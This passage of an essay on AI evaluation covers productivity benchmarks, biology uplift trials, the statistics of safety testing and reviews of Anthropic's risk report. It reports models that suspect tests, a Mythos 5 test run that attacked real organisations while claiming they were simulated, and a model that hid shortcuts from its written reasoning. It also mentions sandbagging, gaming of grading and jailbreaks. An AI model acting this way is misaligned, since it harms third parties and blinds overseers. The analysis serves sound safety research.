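Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage by bottlenecks. If people still have to review, combine and release the code, extra code soon stops helping. They describe each stage with a formula in which AI output and human work are poor substitutes for each other. A simplified version with one stage and equal weights is

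output = (½ C⁻³ + ½ H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where C is the amount of code, H is the amount of human work at the next stage, and both equal 1 before AI. The exponent of −3 corresponds to their estimate of how badly one replaces the other (an elasticity of substitution of 0.25). If C rises to 2.8 and H stays the same, output rises by only 24%. Unlimited code would raise it by 26%. But if human capacity also grew by half, output would rise by 80%.

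The formula fits the pattern well, but Demirer's team estimated the 0.25 from that same pattern, so the fit is weak evidence that bottlenecks are the cause. The pressure on reviewers in He's study is more direct evidence, since AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a merge. Still, the share of pull requests that got merged fell only slightly, because the company automated much of its reviewing. Any bottleneck that kept products from shipping would have had to come later, for example in testing, planning or agreeing on what to build.

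Developers' gains in output from AI seem to depend more on how much they use it than on how long ago they started. In He's study, output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and rose further as the developer used it more, but the average gain barely grew after the first month. The heaviest users were producing about three times as much as before within a month or so of starting, and stayed near that level, while light users gained nothing. Heavy users may have been people whose output was about to rise anyway. Adoption may also take time, since Epoch AI found a small but growing share of days on which a contributor to OpenAI's Codex project did work that AI models estimated would have taken more than 24 hours unaided.

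A third possibility is that the benchmarks measured a narrow part of the job. Epoch AI notes that SWE-bench Verified mostly tests simple bug fixes in a few well-known repositories. In He's study, AI raised output by 44% in newer repositories but by only 12%, a statistically uncertain estimate, in older ones, where a programmer needs to know more about how the parts fit together. On this view, a high score has weak construct validity as a measure of software engineering, and more reviewers or more practice would not close the gap.

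None of these explanations fully accounts for the flat use of new apps. Those apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet, and Demirer's team can't tell which. App stores also leave out software that companies write for themselves, so app store data may miss some of the benefit.

A large company could test these explanations by giving all its teams the same AI tools and randomly choosing some to get extra people for review, testing and release. If bottlenecks are the main cause, those teams should soon release much more than the others. If adoption takes time, releases should climb in both groups over a year or two, even if the company keeps using the same model. If the models lack skills that the benchmarks don't test, neither extra people nor more time should help much, and releases should rise only with a model that does better on tasks such as working out conflicting requirements.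 The company would also need to count service failures and later repairs, because a team can release more by checking less.

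## Tests of AI safety

When a coding benchmark overstates a model's ability, the people who rely on the score mostly lose time and money. A wrong result in a safety test could lead a company to release a model that helps someone make a weapon, or one that breaks into other people's computers. Companies and governments run safety tests to find out whether a model could help someone cause serious harm, and whether it will behave well when it matters.

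In a test of dangerous ability, the more serious error is a score that is too low, because it makes a capable model look harmless. The reverse is true in a test of behaviour, where a score that is too high makes a model that sometimes misbehaves look trustworthy.

Safety tests also give stronger evidence that a model can do something dangerous than that it can't or won't. A model that correctly answers hard questions about viruses probably has the knowledge, but one that answers them badly may lack the knowledge, have had poor tools or an unskilled tester, or have done badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Similarly, one serious misdeed proves that a model can misbehave, but a long run of good behaviour doesn't show what it would do in untested situations.

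People who test AI models for dangerous abilities try to get the highest score they can, but even that score may understate what a model can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that testers can probably get more out of a model than amateurs can, but may not match a hostile state, which has more money and its own specialists. Testers can't easily find out how far behind a state they are, because governments keep these capabilities secret.

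### Virology questions and a laboratory trial

The Virology Capabilities Test consists of difficult questions about practical problems in virus laboratories. In the 2025 paper that introduced it, OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their specialities.

AI also helps beginners with this test. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices who could use language models averaged 27.7%, while those with only the internet averaged 5.1%. Across all the study's benchmarks, AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The two groups did about equally well only on a virology task with long written answers. Everyone had received the main research paper for that task, so AI may have helped on the other tasks largely by finding information.

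In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work, which is different from answering questions on a screen. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The team randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading AI models, with the models' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had the internet without AI. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory on five tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus. They were taught only how to work safely and, before being assigned to groups, how to use AI.

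Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, and so did five people without it (6.6%). The trial found no sign that AI helped novices finish, but so few people finished in either group that it could easily have missed a real benefit. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

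The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically clear. On growing cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group also tended to get further through the tasks they didn't finish. Hong and colleagues pooled these results after the trial and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have slightly lowered the success rate or more than doubled it.

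On the virology question test, by comparison, novices scored more than five times as high with AI. A forecast of laboratory success based on that figure would have been wrong by a factor of at least two. The test therefore has weak construct validity as a measure of how much AI helps novices in the laboratory.

Hong and colleagues offer some reasons for the gap. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language, and they can spot a bad answer and ask a better follow-up question, which novices often can't do. On one task, the models frequently gave wrong details, and the AI group asked for materials sooner than the other group but was no more likely to ask for the right ones. Some laboratory skills are also easier to learn by watching, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group's opinion of AI fell while the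 other group's rose.

### Why the trial does not cover newer models

The trial began in June 2025 with models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 became available two weeks before the trial ended. Several generations of models have appeared since, and a trial of this kind goes out of date quickly. METR's two trials with programmers began only six months apart, and their results suggested opposite effects.

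People are also getting better at using the models. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work, although the models could have commented on one. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case, partly because future users may have better tools built on the models. The trial also did not include trained biologists, who could gain more from AI because they can recognise its mistakes.

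There is only thin evidence that newer models help more. In October 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company had "seen concerning results in bio uplift trials", which test how much AI helps people with biology, and had blocked possible attempts to misuse its models for biological weapons. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints the statement, which contains no figures. Amodei was defending his company's safety record, but he gave these results as a reason for keeping strict biological filters, which he says cost the company business.

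The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its filters, from May 2025 to April 2026. The possibility of such gaps is a good reason to test models without their filters, as Hong's team did, because the result shows how much protection depends on the filters working.

### No failures in 1,000 tests

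Tests of behaviour have a statistical problem of their own. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share p of all cases, and testers run n independent tests. The chance that they see no failure at all is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If an AI system passes 1,000 safety tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 0.3%. At a million uses a day, a failure rate of 0.3% would mean 3,000 failures daily.

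| Tests without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day this allows, at a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

The tests can't show that the true failure rate is far below the limit or zero, though it may be. For some failures, even one a day would be too many.

The formula is also valid only if the tests are independent, which they seldom are. If a team writes 50 scenarios and rewords each one 20 times, it has run 1,000 tests, but a model that handles one version well will probably handle the other 19 well too. In the worst case, the team has only 50 independent tests, and the upper limit rises to about 6%.

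Failures may also be concentrated in a rare kind of situation. Suppose one use in 10,000 puts a model in a situation where it misbehaves 20% of the time. A million uses a day would then produce about 20 failures. A thousand tests drawn at random from ordinary use would have only about a 2% chance of showing a failure, while 40 tests of that situation would probably show about eight. Weather researchers who tested models on the strongest cyclones knew which storms to look for, but safety testers have to guess which situations are dangerous.

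Rare failures in protein structure prediction were tolerable because biologists could check important details in the laboratory. An AI model's average behaviour is a much poorer guide to its safety, because a few very bad actions could outweigh millions of harmless ones.

Searching records of what models have already done provides a larger sample, but someone has to recognise the failures in it. Anthropic searched for cases where its models had got into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It first scanned about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did) and found three incidents. That scan missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later search of roughly 481 million transcripts. A first filter flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found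 the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

This is reassuring, but how reassuring depends on how many incidents the search would miss. It found all four known incidents. By the same kind of calculation as above, a search that misses half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, so this success alone barely rules out such a search. Its designers also already knew what those four incidents looked like.

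### Models that suspect a test

All these calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. To learn how a model behaves when nobody is checking, testers have to hide the fact that it is being tested. CASP's organisers only had to hide the answers, because a protein's shape is the same whether or not it is used in a contest.

Testers are finding it harder to assess AI safety because models can suspect that they are being tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of its behaviour) in 96% of cases. OpenAI has also said that its newer models can often tell when they are in a test, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models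 increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

If a model passes all of 1,000 safety tests, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate in real use is 0.3%. But in the worst case, the model behaves perfectly whenever it considers that it might be in a test. If it considers this in 96% of the tests, only the other 40 are informative, and the upper limit rises to about 7%, or more than 70,000 failures a day at a million daily uses. The true rate is probably much lower, because a model that considers that possibility may still behave as it would otherwise, but the 1,000 results can't show how much lower.

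Anthropic has tried to measure when suspicion of being tested affects what a model does. Its researchers examine signals inside the model as it works, and another model judges whether awareness of being tested shaped a real choice. It did in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts from one set of automated tests, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. In a LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little indication of how, or how much, the awareness changed the model's behaviour. The objection is fair, because readers need to know whether the model behaves better or worse when it suspects a test, and the 43% is compatible with either.

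A model that detects that it is being tested might behave better in order to pass, or worse because nothing in the test is real.

### A test that harmed real people

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, which had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one of those runs, it attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people will install.

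In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the test as a simulation for AISI and ran it again. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though less prominently.

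CASP's assessors can check a low score against the laboratory's data, but safety testers have no agreed reference answer for why a model misbehaved. Mythos 5 may have mistaken real people for simulated ones, in which case its failure is weak evidence of how it would treat people it recognised as real. Or it may have used the idea that they were simulated as an excuse to finish the task. The second explanation fits its answers to direct questions better. AISI's investigators advise other testers to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that nothing is real.

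Anthropic's own interpretation has changed. Three of the four incidents that its transcript search covered became public in July 2026. In those tests, built by another organisation, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the open internet. According to a list of criticisms that Mowshowitz summarises, the company wrote to Congress that such incidents were best understood as a result of the faulty setup and not as evidence of bad goals. It later retreated from that letter. By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed weak operational security but also the models' own motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

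A model that behaves harmfully when it mistakes its situation for a test can also do harm in real use, for example if it treats a customer's real network as a simulation.

### What a model writes and what it does

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it for signs of trouble. According to AISI, developers typically have one AI model review both the actions and the written reasoning of another. The reasoning is a proxy for something developers care about but can't measure directly, so it is useful only while the two stay connected.

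*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that penalized the model for taking shortcuts, meaning ways of getting credit without doing the task as intended. Google meant the penalty to apply only to the model's actions, but accidentally applied it to the model's written reasoning too. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

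A developer who saw only the first figure would have thought the training was a great success. But if the two percentages are shares of all shortcuts and the number of tasks stayed the same, the model took fewer shortcuts after the penalty while the number it left out of its reasoning nearly doubled. For every 100 shortcuts it took before the penalty, it mentioned 89 and left out 11. Afterwards it took about 54, of which it mentioned about 35 and left out about 20.

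Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. This protects the proxy against one kind of damage, but other causes may still lead models to stop writing useful reasoning. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* draws on 25 expert interviews and lists more than 20 ways current oversight methods could get worse. One is a switch to models that reason entirely in internal signals, with no text to read. Few people routinely track such changes, so some of the loss could go unnoticed.

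Testers can also ignore a model's reasoning and watch what it does in a honeypot, a staged situation that tempts it to misbehave. Google reports that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it to, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. The experts AISI interviewed disagreed about whether evidence from honeypots means much. A clean result is weaker evidence if the staging is unconvincing, because a model that recognizes the test may behave well only because it is being tested.

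### Anthropic's risk report and its reviewers

Since no single test settles whether a model is safe, companies combine many kinds of evidence into a written argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is one of the most detailed. A large part of it concerns misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic argues for a series of claims, among them:

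- Its models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide.
- The misalignment it knows about is unlikely to do much harm.
- Severe misalignment that affects everything a model does, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely.
- Monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from most of the rest.

The company concludes from these that the risk of catastrophic harm is low. In February it had called the risk very low. It also lists ways it could be wrong, including that its models may suspect tests more often than it believes and that dangerous abilities could appear suddenly in larger models.

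METR reviewed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that its conclusion was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of the safeguards or Anthropic's efforts to train good behaviour. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

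The reason for agreeing affects what the review implies about later models. If a model is safe because it behaves well, a more capable model with the same training might be safe too. But if it is safe because it could not carry out a catastrophe, there is less reason for reassurance as ability improves. The review therefore provides evidence about the models Anthropic had in July 2026, but little evidence that their successors will be safe.

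METR has reached a similar verdict on another part of Anthropic's case, the risk that models will automate research and development. In May, METR (2026) agreed that this risk was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, but found the evidence in Anthropic's February report inadequate. The report relied partly on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report, but later evidence that the model could not do such research persuaded it. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

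In terms of Freiesleben and Zezulka's formula, METR accepted the inference but doubted that the measurements and assumptions supported it. A reader told only that an outside reviewer agreed would not learn of these doubts.

The weight each review deserves depends partly on the reviewer's access and independence. Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or cut their review, though it removed nothing. METR saw much more for the November work, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the material could help other AI developers.

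In September, Amodei proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators such as METR the kind of continuing access that employees have, and said that Anthropic would start doing so. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them.

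METR is willing to publish harsh criticism, which is evidence that it doesn't simply serve Anthropic. But the objection about authority is sound, because Anthropic decides what METR sees and how much of it the public can read. In CASP, no entrant can decide what the assessors see.

### What testing has achieved

The failures that safety tests have found are some of the best arguments for running them. The AISI incident was a serious mistake in running a test, but it also exposed a fault in Mythos 5 that a customer might otherwise have discovered. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests, and Anthropic changed its security practices. A failure like this is informative even without a large sample, and people can act on it without an argument about upper limits.

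AISI also passes its findings to AI developers, which use them to strengthen their safeguards, according to the UK government. Its testers look for universal jailbreaks, which are general methods of getting round a model's safety rules. The time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, a roughly 40-fold increase. They still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

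This measure avoids several of the problems above. The testers either get round the rules or they don't, so the result's meaning is less open to dispute. They are trying to make the safeguards fail, so a longer time is a sign that the safeguards are strong. It also matters less whether the model suspects a test, because a safeguard that works only when the model is suspicious will fail once an attacker finds a request that arouses no suspicion.

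AISI concludes from interviews and research that existing oversight methods largely work well on today's systems. It expects them to weaken because they rely on features that future models may not have, such as readable reasoning and a limited ability to game tests. The hours its testers needed to find a jailbreak also don't show how long others would need. A better-equipped group might be faster, and once someone publishes a working method, everyone else needs almost no time.
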